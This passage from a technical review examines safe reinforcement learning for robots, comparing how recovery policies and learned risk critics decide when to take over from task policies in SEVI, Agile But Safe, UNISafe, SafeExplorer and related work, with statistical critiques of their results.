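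It is less clear whether the second number measures uncertainty. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which introduced the technique, shows that the estimates vary with the strength of the penalty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) concludes that the estimates have no quantitative meaning and are useful only for comparisons, such as spotting unfamiliar inputs. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the technique to clicks on search results, treats it as a heuristic. SEVI mostly needs comparisons, and one test suggests it gets them right. Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 trajectories from one place where the robot tended to get stuck. Estimated uncertainty on 50 new trajectories from the same place fell as training data increased. A fixed threshold still depends on the estimates keeping the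 same scale in new scenes.

The detection figures also include an unexplained result. When the researchers added uncertainty as a second trigger for alarms, the true-negative rate rose in all six settings, for example from 0.64 to 0.91 in the shifted USB task. With the same critic and risk threshold, a second trigger can only add alarms, so the rate should have fallen or stayed the same. The version without uncertainty must have differed in some other way. It may have had a lower risk threshold, since it had to catch all danger using the risk estimate alone.

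A result in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) helps explain how estimating uncertainty as well as risk could reduce false alarms. The paper groups similar situations and actions into cells and considers a filter that makes one decision per cell. If 30 of 100 safe actions share a cell with a dangerous one, the filter has to refuse at least those 30 to refuse every dangerous action. Likewise, a critic that outputs only risk has to treat all actions with a risk estimate of 0.5 alike. If the dangerous ones also have higher uncertainty, a threshold on uncertainty can separate them from the safe ones. This doesn't help when the network that processes the images produces the same features for a safe scene and a dangerous one, because both estimates are computed from those features.

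### Results during training

Shithil and Liu then trained task policies with each method. The table shows the final policy's success rate, followed by the total number of violations during training.

| Method | Block plucking | Nut transport | USB insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 0.67 / 270 | 0.52 / 450 | 0.71 / 56 |
| Point-estimate critic | 0.75 / 220 | 0.61 / 358 | 0.68 / 35 |
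| SEVI, risk trigger only | 0.77 / 234 | 0.63 / 360 | 0.66 / 32 |
| SEVI, both triggers | 0.81 / 154 | 0.67 / 310 | 0.83 / 15 |

In the USB task, SEVI had 57.1% fewer violations than the point-estimate method, and success rose from 0.68 to 0.83. Violations fell by 30% in block plucking but only 13.4% in nut transport. With the risk trigger alone, SEVI did about as well as the point-estimate critic, so the improvement came from the uncertainty trigger.

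The nut result is surprising because detection improved most in that task. In familiar conditions, the share of unsafe trajectories that the critic missed fell by 56%, from 0.77 to 0.34. In the USB task, a similar reduction, from 0.42 to 0.18, came with a 57% drop in violations. The comparison is rough because the detection figures come from separate trajectories, but it suggests that many of the nut alarms came too late or that the recovery policy couldn't use them. Knowing which policy was in control when violations happened would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report it. The same ambiguity arises in Recovery RL's Object Extraction task.

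Across the three tasks, the combined trigger led to 23.5% fewer violations than the risk trigger alone and 31.1% fewer than the uncertainty trigger alone, so uncertainty alone performed worst. This makes sense because a critic with plenty of data on a dangerous action has low uncertainty about it, so the uncertainty trigger doesn't fire.

Shithil and Liu moved both thresholds by 20% to test how much their exact values matter. Success changed by less than 8% in block plucking, 9% in nut transport and 5% in the USB task. Moving the thresholds this far changes the zone considerably. In the USB task, a violation that is certain to happen would trigger takeover 24 steps ahead at the higher risk threshold and 65 steps ahead at the lower one. But they report only success, so violations may have risen when the zone shrank. In the two simulated tasks, a change in success close to the stated limits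 would also be as large as SEVI's lead over the point-estimate critic.

### Why a larger zone raised success

In one USB comparison, Shithil and Liu switched on the uncertainty trigger while keeping the critic and the thresholds fixed. Success rose from 0.64 to 0.82 and violations fell from 32 to 16, even though the extra trigger enlarges the zone and more takeovers might be expected to interfere with the task. They got nearly the same result with a different style of recovery movement.

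Extra takeovers probably did little to reduce task success in this setup. The recovery policy had learned short corrections that returned the arm to where the task policy could continue, whereas the recovery policy in the first section kept the cart from ever reaching its mark. A jammed or badly pressed connector also tends to ruin the attempt, so preventing a violation often allows the attempt to succeed.

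The extra takeovers may even have helped the task policy learn. In SEVI, the task policy trains on the actions the robot executed, including the recovery policy's, so each takeover can show it a correction that originally came from a human. In the USB run the researchers plotted, the intervention rate fell as the task policy improved, although they acknowledge that control can switch repeatedly near failure boundaries early in training.

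### What three hardware runs can show

Each USB result is an average over three three-hour training runs, with 50 test attempts for each final policy, or 150 per method. The 50 attempts in a run all use the same policy, so they are little help in estimating how much training varies. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between repeated trials and repeated training. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, recommends treating the run as the statistical unit, or otherwise accounting for the dependence, when outcomes within a run affect one another.

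If each run counts as one observation, a Welch t-test on the reported means and standard deviations (35 ± 3 and 15 ± 4 violations) gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 28 for the reduction in violations. The interval for the gain in success is roughly 7 to 23 percentage points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

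The simulated gains in success are much smaller, at six percentage points over the point-estimate critic in both tasks. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per policy, but Shithil and Liu ran 100. The 2026 review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* repeats another robotics team's warning that many papers in the field may be measuring statistical noise.

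The error bars on the simulated success rates don't settle the matter, because they are inconsistent with the stated protocol. For the point-estimate critic in nut transport, Shithil and Liu report a success rate of 0.61 ± 0.01, the mean and standard deviation over five runs of 20 attempts each. Each run's success rate must therefore be a multiple of 0.05, and five such rates with a mean of 0.61 have a standard deviation of at least 0.02. Chance alone would typically produce a standard deviation of about 0.11.

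The hardware runs also used the same recovery policy and thresholds, so they mainly show how much the training of the task policy varies. The researchers tested only prediction under distribution shift, so no result shows how many violations SEVI prevents when the scene around the USB slot changes.

### Safety filters built on world models

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found the same weakness in a different kind of system, which relies on a world model. A world model is a neural network that predicts how the robot's observations will change after each action. The critic and the recovery policy learn entirely from these predictions. In one example, a simulated car drives into an obstacle that no training trajectory had entered, and the world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. A critic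 that learns from this prediction will rate driving into the obstacle as safe.

Their method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of five or ten additional networks to predict the next state and measures how much their predictions disagree. It treats strong disagreement as a failure, both while the critic and recovery policy are learning and while the robot is running. UNISafe's recovery policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar states, whereas SEVI's learns only to lower the estimated risk.

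For the car, Seo and colleagues could calculate exactly which states were unsafe. They trained on 1,000 careful trajectories and 50 random ones. A critic based only on recorded failures rated 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. Of the drives from 181 safe starting points facing the obstacle, 63% stayed safe with the first critic and 82% with UNISafe. With 500 random trajectories instead of 50, the two critics were equally accurate, which supports the view that missing data had caused the errors.

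UNISafe's performance depended heavily on its uncertainty threshold. In a version of the car task without any recorded failures, it missed 5% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this to 56%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased false alarms from 7% to 15%. SEVI's 20% test would not have revealed such a jump in missed unsafe states, because it measured only success.

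Seo and colleagues also simulated a block-plucking task much like SEVI's, with 1,000 starting positions. Without a filter, 41% of attempts failed and 58% succeeded. The filter based only on recorded failures overrode 7.2% of actions and lowered the failure rate to 30%. UNISafe overrode 37.7% and lowered it to 20%. Compared with the first filter, UNISafe raised success from 68% to 72%, but unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. They also tried a filter with a cruder measure of uncertainty that didn't separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness. It overrode 50.9% of actions and lowered the failure rate to 18%, but 28% of attempts went unfinished and 54% succeeded, fewer than without a filter.

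A test on a physical robot arm replayed 50 recorded sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the simpler filter and 8% with UNISafe. Because every sequence had originally ended in failure, the test couldn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a safe move.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) later tested UNISafe in new settings and found that it could either miss danger or be too cautious. In one test, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's networks kept making similar predictions, so the uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. In the other, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers made the world model's predictions less accurate, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the methods, but its uncertainty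 crossed the threshold so often that the robot frequently stalled.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly, by comparing each prediction with what the robot observes next. The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery area, and the recovery policy steered the car away in time. This signal appears only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it helps only if the recovery policy still has time to act.

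## Agile But Safe: late takeover on a fast-moving robot

The faster a robot moves, the farther it travels while a takeover is delayed. In a tenth of a second, it covers 10 cm at 1 m/s and 31 cm at 3.1 m/s. With the same braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, as it did for the cart in the first section, so the faster robot also needs nearly ten times as much room to stop. Earlier four-legged robots that avoided obstacles typically stayed below 1 m/s. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) paired a fast task policy with a recovery policy, which let a 12 kg quadruped, the Unitree Go1, run among obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s.

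The task policy in Agile But Safe, called the agile policy, controls the robot's 12 joints directly and learns to reach a goal position as fast as it can. Unlike the task policy in Recovery RL, it receives a penalty for every collision, so it avoids most obstacles without help. It perceives obstacles as 11 distances, measured along rays that fan out across 90 degrees in front of the robot. On the physical robot, another network estimates these distances from a depth camera.

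### What the value network predicts

Once the agile policy had finished training, the researchers recorded 200,000 simulated runs of it and trained a value network on them. The network estimates a *reach-avoid value*, which is negative if the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision and positive if it will collide or run out of time. Two functions define the value. The first, l(s) = tanh(ln(d / 0.5)), depends on the distance d to the goal in metres and is negative within half a metre of it. The second, ζ(s), is 1 during a collision and −1 otherwise. If s′ is the state that follows s under the agile policy, then

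V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } }

If a run ends safely 0.25 m from the goal, l is −0.6 there, and the formula gives every earlier state the same value. If the robot collides instead, the value at the collision is 1. The states before the collision take their value from l, which is 0.98 at 5 m from the goal and 0.6 at 1 m, so their values are all positive.

For training, He and colleagues add a discount to this equation but set it to 0.999999, so a distant collision counts almost as much as a near one. The alarm therefore has no built-in warning time of the kind calculated for Recovery RL, and it can sound as soon as the robot's speed, the goal and the rays show that the agile policy will fail.

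The network also learns from the agile policy alone, so successful recoveries don't shrink the zone as they can in Recovery RL. The drawback is that a state belongs to the zone if the agile policy would fail there, whether or not the recovery policy could do better.

### One network for the alarm and the escape

The recovery policy takes over when the value reaches −0.05. It receives no sensor readings of obstacles. It receives a velocity command (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate) and makes the robot match it as quickly as possible, dropping the robot onto its knees if that helps it brake. The command comes from a search over velocities that the value network scores below −0.05 at the robot's current position. The search picks the one that would bring the robot closest to the goal over the next 0.05 s.

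As in Recovery RL, one estimation error can therefore both prevent a needed takeover and misdirect the recovery. Suppose the network underestimates the danger of a post on the robot's left. If the robot runs towards the post, the recovery policy does not take over. If a different obstacle triggers takeover, the search may steer the robot into the post, because the network rates that direction as safe. The search also makes such errors more likely to matter because it favours commands that lead towards the goal. When an obstacle blocks the way, it tends to choose commands the network rates as barely safe, where a small underestimate of the danger is enough to let a dangerous command through. In an example that He and colleagues plot, the chosen commands always satisfied the safety condition, but the same value network was used to check that condition.

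The search also assumes that the robot already moves at the commanded velocity. A robot running at 3 m/s that receives a command for 1 m/s travels farther while it slows down than one already moving at 1 m/s, and the value for 1 m/s at its current position doesn't include that extra distance. The search can therefore approve a velocity that would be safe only if the robot could adopt it instantly. A takeover at top speed usually requires a large change in velocity, because the recovery policy was trained on forward commands of at most 1.5 m/s.

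A test of the training labels shows that the collision rate depends heavily on the shape of the zone. The raw collision signal ζ jumps from −1 to 1 at impact. Agile But Safe replaces this jump with a ramp from −0.8 to 1 over the last ten steps up to each collision. Because V can't be lower than ζ, the last six of those steps get a training target above the takeover threshold, whatever the network estimates for the step that follows. Without the ramp, the network failed to flag the sides of obstacles and had pockets of low value directly in front of them, and the collision rate was 14.7% instead of 5.7%. Success was slightly higher without the ramp (81.7% against 79.1%), and so was average speed, so someone who looked only at task performance would not have noticed that the zone was worse.

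### Results with and without recovery

Agile But Safe tested its system in simulation with eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 m rectangle, which was more crowded than most of the training. The results are averages over three trained versions of each method, with 10,000 random episodes. For comparison, the paper also tested a single policy trained with a collision constraint, both on its own and with the recovery system added.

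| Method | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Constrained policy alone | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Constrained policy with recovery | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

(The last timeout rate is the remainder after successes and collisions.)

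Recovery removed about three quarters of the agile policy's collisions, but success rose by less than two percentage points while timeouts rose by 14. On balance, most of the avoided collisions became timeouts, in which the robot stayed safe but never reached its goal. The researchers attribute the timeouts to obstacles dense enough to trap the robot, a common problem for planners that use only local information. They describe the loss of agility as minor, but their speed figures cover only successful runs, which excludes the robots that got stuck. Adding recovery to the constrained policy had a worse result, since success fell by about as much as collisions did.

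The system also worked well with a faster agile policy. Doubling the reward for speed raised the agile policy's collision rate from 21.7% to 26.1%, but with recovery the rate was 4.4%, no higher than before the change. Agile But Safe doesn't report which policy was in control during the remaining collisions, so they could be due to missed alarms, late takeovers or bad escapes.

Agile But Safe also varied the threshold between −0.001 and −0.1. The collision rate stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% and the success rate between 75.8% and 79.1%, which the paper interprets as robustness. However, these changes may have barely moved the recovery zone. Successful runs have targets well below zero and failed runs have targets well above it, so the network outputs a value near zero mainly where it can't distinguish the two and averages their targets. If failed runs have a target of 0.98 and successful runs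 −0.6, the average reaches −0.05 when about 35% of the runs fail. It reaches −0.001 at 38% and −0.1 at 32%. On these assumptions, every threshold tested left the agile policy in control at a failure risk of up to roughly one in three.

The researchers ran ten trials with the physical robot at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. The full system succeeded nine or ten times at each. Compared with the full system, the agile policy alone was faster but collided more often, and the constrained policy was slower and less safe. In demonstration runs, the robot averaged 1.5 m/s in a dim corridor with people moving about, 2.1 m/s in a hall and 2.3 m/s outdoors. Nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%, so the trials show that the system works outside simulation but don't establish how rarely it collides.

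The system's only collision in the corridor happened because the network that estimates the ray distances failed to detect an object in the poor light. The agile policy, the alarm and the escape search all rely on those distances, so the object was missing from the input to all three.

Moving obstacles cause a different problem, because the value network was trained only with static ones. Its input is a single set of distances, which doesn't show whether an obstacle is approaching. If the robot runs at 3 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, the gap closes at 4.5 m/s, but the network estimates the danger as if the gap closed at 3 m/s, so the recovery policy takes over late. The robot still dodged a swinging leg and a moving stroller, so it can tolerate some of this error. But He and colleagues warn that it may collide with anything that moves faster than the recovery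 policy can move the robot.

### More caution before takeover

A late takeover should do less harm if the task policy has already become careful. In Agile But Safe, the value network can affect the agile policy only by replacing it. *UPPS-RL*, Peiyu Yang's 2025 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, makes the task policy more cautious before replacing it. The thesis simulates a quadruped that has to keep to a commanded velocity over steps, slopes and pits. A risk network uses nearly the same recursion as the reach-avoid value, but rewards keeping to the command instead of reaching a goal, and counts stumbles and excessive tilting as failures along with collisions. Its output runs from −1 to 1. As the estimated risk rises from 0 to 0.8, the task policy shifts gradually from aggressive to cautious, and above 0.8 the recovery policy takes over.

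The same network then chooses the escape direction. It estimates the risk of evenly spaced headings at 0.5 m/s, assuming the robot can follow each one perfectly, and the recovery policy gets the heading with the lowest risk. As its third job, the network sets how aggressive the task policy is, so an underestimate can also make that policy too bold. Yang trained the network on data from the task policy's neutral setting, arguing that these data reflect the risk of the terrain itself. But the robot uses the most aggressive setting wherever the estimated risk is zero or less. The training data didn't include that setting, so the real risk there is probably higher than the estimate.

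The experiments show that takeover can cause failures that the task policy would have avoided by stopping. Facing steps 12 cm high, the adaptive task policy alone stopped in front of them in 39 of 40 trials and failed once. Yang then added an ordinary walking policy as the recovery policy. The robot no longer stopped by itself in any trial, and it failed in 7 of 40. With a recovery policy trained for balance, it failed in none. In a separate test from random tilts and speeds, the ordinary policy regained control in 57.5% of trials and the specialised one in 95%. The recovery zone evidently included situations that the task policy could have handled, but this caused failures only with the weaker recovery policy.

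Walking down 12 cm steps gave the opposite result. Half the trials failed without a recovery policy, half failed with the weaker one, and 37.5% failed with the better one. No trial ended in a successful recovery. On these steps the robot tends to pitch forward and roll over. The alarm may have come too late or not at all, or neither recovery policy may have been able to stop a roll once it began. These results all come from simulation because the laboratory's robot had broken down.

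### The last moment at which a switch is safe

Agile But Safe checks at every step whether the value has crossed a threshold. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, make the switching time itself the thing to optimise. They need a recovery controller whose behaviour they can model, and a reference trajectory that this controller would follow. Around the trajectory they construct a tube, which contains every state within a distance r of it. (They measure distance with a metric chosen to suit the controller's dynamics.) They must verify in advance that everything in the tube is safe, that the recovery controller never needs more force there than the robot has, and that it pulls nearby trajectories together at a rate of at least γ. If it takes over inside the tube at time τ, the distance L to the reference then satisfies

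L(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) · L(τ)

The robot therefore stays in the tube and converges on the reference. A second theorem shows that a disturbance can't push the robot out if the disturbance is no larger than γr in the same metric. The task policy can be almost anything, including a neural network, as long as its commands stay within the robot's limits.

To choose the switching time, a monitor predicts the path the robot will follow under the task policy and finds when that path first leaves the tube. The switch must happen by then, even if the path later returns, because the robot would meanwhile pass through states from which it has not been shown to be able to recover. Checking only the state at the moment of switching would miss this. The optimiser chooses among the permitted times based on how far the robot has drifted from the reference, how much a short spell of recovery would help compared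 with carrying on, and how abruptly the controls would change. All the permitted times are safe, so a poor choice affects only performance. The prediction can be wrong, so the monitor also keeps checking the measured state.

Berrueta and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size. The task controller's plan used a radius of 0.30 m, but the true obstacle measured between 0.66 and 0.80 m from its centre along each axis. The recovery controller used 0.80 m. Their method reached the goal in all 20 trials, in 5.2 s on average. A safety filter that blended the commands of the same two controllers also succeeded every time but took 6.7 s. In 7 trials the quadrotor reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching immediately saved it. A more standard filter crashed in all 20 trials, but the researchers had set it to avoid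 only the 0.30 m ball, so its failure is weak evidence about filters in general.

The tube allowed a deviation of at most 8 cm from the recovery trajectory, so the task controller can't have flown its own route for long. Much of the time saved probably came from not blending the two sets of commands. The researchers also ran the method on a full-size autonomous racecar in the rain, where it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line. In both cases they could model the recovery controller, but the Go1's value network is learned only from recorded runs, and nobody has verified a tube around the robot's escapes.

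### Which states are worth taking over in

The reach-avoid value separates states that the task policy can handle from those it can't, but some of the states it can't handle are also impossible to recover from. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) also learn the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. They define the *feasible set* of an existing driving policy as the states from which it would stay safe forever. The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which some correction can bring the car safely back into it. This is a stricter condition than avoiding a crash, because the car has to return to a state that the original policy can handle. The system adds a learned correction to the policy's output when the car enters the recoverable set, and removes it once the car is back in the feasible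 set.

A first network learns the feasible set by starting with every state that is safe at present and removing those from which the original policy later gets into trouble. A second network learns how quickly the car can return. If the car can reach the feasible set in T steps without an accident, the value is β^T, where β is a discount below 1, and if it can't return safely the value is 0. The best achievable value satisfies

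G(s) = β · max over actions a of G(f(s, a))

outside the feasible and unsafe sets, with G equal to 1 in the feasible set and 0 in unsafe states. Here f gives the next state. Guan and Li show that this equation has a single solution, which identifies all the recoverable states and the fastest way back from each.

The guarantee assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, that both sets are exact, and that any disturbance leaves the car inside one of them. In practice, neural networks approximate both sets, and thresholds on their outputs determine when the correction is applied. A threshold on G can misclassify a state as unrecoverable when recovery is slow but possible, because β^T falls with every extra step.

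In simulations of 1,708 urban driving scenarios from the nuPlan dataset, the method reduced safety incidents by 48% and largely preserved the original policy's driving performance. The remaining incidents could include some that no correction could have prevented and some caused by errors in the two networks. Although the alarm and escape networks are separate, their errors aren't independent, because the escape network learns to steer towards whatever the alarm network labels feasible. If that label is wrong, the correction can steer the car into a state that the original policy can't handle and then switch off.

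## SafeExplorer: the same robots trained with zones of different size

Agile But Safe tested thresholds that may have barely changed the recovery zone. *SafeExplorer*, posted by Elham Daneshmand and colleagues in July 2026, varies the zone's size over a much wider range while keeping the robot, the recovery policy and the learning method the same, so it comes close to a controlled test of zone size.

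### Three simulated robots and a boundary set by hand

HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves only within a vertical plane. Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. The third robot is a model of the Unitree Go1, the quadruped used in Agile But Safe, and must follow a commanded velocity. A fall ends the episode.

The task policy learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly collects fresh experience and makes small adjustments to the policy. The recovery policy is trained beforehand to stabilise the robot from randomised postures and then stays fixed. Time steps under its control earn no reward in the learning signal, which discourages the task policy from entering the recovery zone. The task policy also learns to imitate successful recoveries.

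The recovery policy takes over when the robot's distance D from its upright posture exceeds a radius d. For HalfCheetah, the distance is

D = √(z² + θ²)

where z is the deviation from normal height in metres and θ is the forward or backward tilt in radians. The other two robots have similar formulas. The safe region contains every state with D ≤ d, and the recovery zone is everything outside it, so a larger radius means a smaller recovery zone.

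Daneshmand and colleagues set this boundary by hand, writing the formulas and choosing the radii, so the experiment can't show how often a learned critic misplaces it. The formulas also ignore speed, so a robot that is toppling fast gets the same distance as one standing still in the same posture. The effect of taking over earlier or later still applies to learned zones, because a robot that is 5 cm from falling is equally hard to save whether a formula or a critic triggered the takeover.

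### Fixed radii

The researchers chose a maximum radius for each robot (2.0 for HalfCheetah, 0.4 for Ant and 0.15 for Go1) and trained with the radius fixed at 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. The table shows means and standard deviations over ten runs. Reward is the average per episode in the last tenth of training, with the recovery policy still available, and isn't comparable between robots. Falls are the total over all of training, which lasted 8 million steps for HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million for Go1. In the last row, the radius starts small and grows.

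| Radius | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah falls | Ant reward | Ant falls | Go1 reward | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,053 ± 1,622 | 1,400 ± 1,102 | 990 ± 2 | 4 ± 3 | 2,852 ± 132 | 2,010 ± 453 |
| 50% | 2,272 ± 524 | 3,487 ± 1,747 | 1,322 ± 616 | 8,233 ± 4,481 | 5,409 ± 92 | 390 ± 43 |
| 75% | 3,154 ± 1,095 | 5,038 ± 3,744 | 724 ± 497 | 17,854 ± 5,284 | 5,558 ± 176 | 813 ± 290 |
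| 100% | 3,904 ± 814 | 3,746 ± 689 | 469 ± 247 | 25,700 ± 9,405 | 5,817 ± 127 | 1,466 ± 306 |
| Growing | 3,855 ± 958 | 15.3 ± 14.7 | 2,698 ± 237 | 866 ± 718 | 5,509 ± 155 | 830 ± 216 |

The effect of zone size is clearest in Ant. Its distance formula gives tilt so little weight that lying upside down adds less than 0.03 to the distance, so the safe region is in effect a band of body heights around 0.75 m. Ant counts as fallen when its body drops below 0.30 m. At the smallest radius, the recovery policy takes over at 0.65 m and has 35 cm to stop the collapse. The larger radii leave it 25, 15 and 5 cm, and the number of falls rises with each increase. At the full radius, Ant fell about once every 310 steps, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

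Ant fell only four times at the smallest radius, but it also earned little reward. It gets one point per step for keeping its body at a healthy height, so it could collect about 1,000 points by standing still for a whole episode. Its reward of 990, with a standard deviation of 2, suggests that it did little else. As with the cart that could never reach its mark, the task policy rarely acts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, similarly object that overly conservative policies severely hinder exploration. But giving Ant's task policy more freedom helped only a little. Reward rose to 1,322 at the 50% radius. Beyond that, shrinking the recovery zone further made Ant less safe and also lowered its reward, presumably because it fell before it could earn much.

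On HalfCheetah, the full radius did not trigger recovery in any of the ten runs. The robot counts as fallen when its height is off by 0.5 m or its tilt reaches 1.57 radians (90 degrees), so the farthest it can get from upright without falling is √(0.5² + 1.57²), or about 1.65. The recovery zone starts at 2.0, so it contains only robots that have already fallen. Training at this radius is therefore the same as training with ordinary PPO, and it produced 3,746 falls, close to the 3,899 with ordinary PPO.

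The shape of HalfCheetah's zone also limits how much a smaller radius can help. The distance formula counts a metre the same as a radian, although the robot can tilt by 1.57 radians but rise or sink by only 0.5 m. If the robot sinks without tilting, it has fallen by the time the distance reaches 0.5, which is the 25% radius. At the 50% radius, a sinking robot triggers recovery before it falls only if it also tilts by about 50 degrees. The same zone can therefore be too small to catch sinking in time while giving ample warning of tilting. The 25% radius had the fewest falls, but there were still 1,400. The differences among the other three radii are small compared with the variation between runs.

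Go1 has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it counts as fallen when its body sinks 8 cm below its normal height. The 50% radius corresponds to 7.5 cm, so the recovery policy takes over just in time, and this setting had the fewest falls. With the two larger radii, recovery starts too late if the robot sinks without tilting. Even so, the full radius led to far fewer falls than the 17,458 without recovery, probably because Go1 usually tilts as it goes down.

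On Go1, the smallest of the four radii surprisingly had the most falls, even though its recovery zone was the largest. At this radius, a tilt of about 2 degrees is enough to trigger a takeover. The researchers don't explain the result. Each takeover may have carried a small risk of its own. In runs with a growing radius, the Go1 recovery policy failed in up to 3% of its interventions, and an agent that triggers it constantly would accumulate such failures. The task policy may also have regained control too briefly each time to learn to walk steadily.

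### Why a growing radius did better

Under the growing schedule, the radius at update u of N is

d(u) = d₀ + d_max · (u − 1) / N

where d_max is the maximum radius and d₀ is 0.01 for HalfCheetah and Ant and 0.05 for Go1. The recovery zone covers almost everything at first and shrinks steadily.

Over a whole run, this radius averages about 1.0 on HalfCheetah and 0.21 on Ant, nearly the same as the fixed radii in the 50% row. But HalfCheetah fell about 15 times instead of 3,487 and Ant 866 times instead of 8,233, and reward was higher on both. The improvement came from having a large zone early in the run and a small one late.

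An untrained task policy loses its balance almost immediately. If the radius is small, the recovery policy takes over while the robot is nearly upright and easy to save, and the task policy can imitate the successful recoveries. By the time the radius has grown large, the task policy can keep the robot balanced unaided. With a large fixed radius, the robot falls from the first update, while a small fixed radius prevents those falls on Ant but also prevents the larger movements needed for running, however good the task policy becomes.

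The HalfCheetah results support this explanation. The robot's growing radius passes 1.65 after about 82% of training, and from then on the recovery policy can't take over. The remaining 1.4 million steps are ordinary PPO, but the task policy can already stay up by then. The whole run produced only about 15 falls. Averaged over training, the recovery policy controlled 7.8% of steps on HalfCheetah, 27.6% on Ant and roughly 12.9% on Go1. By the end, its share was zero on HalfCheetah and Ant and about 5% on Go1.

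On Go1, the growing radius had no clear advantage. The fixed 50% radius earned almost the same reward with less than half as many falls, and the 75% radius matched the growing schedule on both reward and falls. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the growing radius helps here by sparing designers a search for a good fixed radius. The comparison is slightly uneven because the formula increases Go1's radius from 0.05 to 0.20, while the fixed settings range from 0.0375 to 0.15.

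The researchers also compared several schedules on Ant, with a maximum radius of 0.56 instead of 0.4 and ten runs each.

| Schedule | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | 2,938 ± 268 | 1,058 ± 934 |
| Logarithmic growth | 3,055 ± 346 | 1,120 ± 752 |
| Growth in four jumps | 1,601 ± 464 | 5,796 ± 2,282 |
| Constant at the maximum | 305 ± 85 | 30,305 ± 6,863 |

The last row shows the value of having a recovery zone at all, not the value of growth, because the constant radius was too large for recovery to work. With a radius of 0.56, the recovery policy would take over when Ant's body is 0.19 m high, well below the 0.30 m at which it counts as fallen, so it could never prevent a collapse. The result is about the same as for PPO without recovery in the same set of runs (a reward of 289 and 33,984 falls).

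The four-jump schedule is more informative because it also starts with a large recovery zone, yet led to 5.5 times as many falls as linear growth. Linear growth lowers Ant's takeover height by roughly half a millimetre per update, so the task policy is exposed to new postures a few at a time. A jump gives it control over a wide range of heights where it has little training. The tie between linear and logarithmic growth suggests that the exact curve matters less than avoiding sudden changes.

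All these schedules set the radius by training time, regardless of how quickly the task policy learns. Recovery RL's zone can shrink before the task policy has learned anything.

### The choice of maximum radius

Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not systematically vary the maximum radius under the growing schedule. They chose each maximum qualitatively, so that the recovery policy would be needed less and less as the radius grew. The fixed-radius results can't show the effect of changing the maximum, because a radius that does badly when used from the first update may be harmless once the task policy is competent.

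A few runs with larger maximums suggest that the maximum matters. When HalfCheetah's was 3.2 instead of 2.0, the recovery policy stopped taking over about halfway through training instead of at 82%, and the average number of falls was 164 instead of 15. These figures come from separate batches of runs, and a repeat at 2.0 had 33 falls, so the radius may explain only part of the difference. On Go1, a maximum of 2.2 makes the radius exceed 8 cm within the first 2% of training. The recovery policy then hardly ever took over, and the reduction in falls compared with PPO shrank from a factor of 21 to a factor of 1.6.

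The reduction factors are fairly stable at the chosen radii. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, reports factors of 233 for HalfCheetah, 48 for Ant and 26 for Go1 from an earlier version with five runs per robot. With ten runs, the factors were 255, 43 and 21.

The researchers did vary the maximum of a growing radius on a fourth robot, Walker2D, a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. They began with an unscaled distance like HalfCheetah's. With their better recovery policy, maximums of 1, 2, 4 and 8 each led to between 33,000 and 35,500 falls, compared with 37,954 for PPO alone. Across all runs with this distance, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never took over. When Walker2D collapses straight down, its distance reaches only about 0.55 before it counts as fallen, and the radius grows past that value in every one of these runs.

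They then divided each deviation by the amount that counts as a fall, so that the distance reaches about 1 when the robot falls, whether it sinks or tips over. Now the radius had a clear effect. Maximums of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 led to 9,634, 17,722 and 29,984 falls, with rewards of 636, 333 and 283, compared with 848 for PPO alone. Changing the radius had made almost no difference while the formula ignored one way of falling. A learned critic can have the same defect if its data contain few examples of one kind of accident, and lowering its risk threshold may then help little.

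### What the task policy can earn alone

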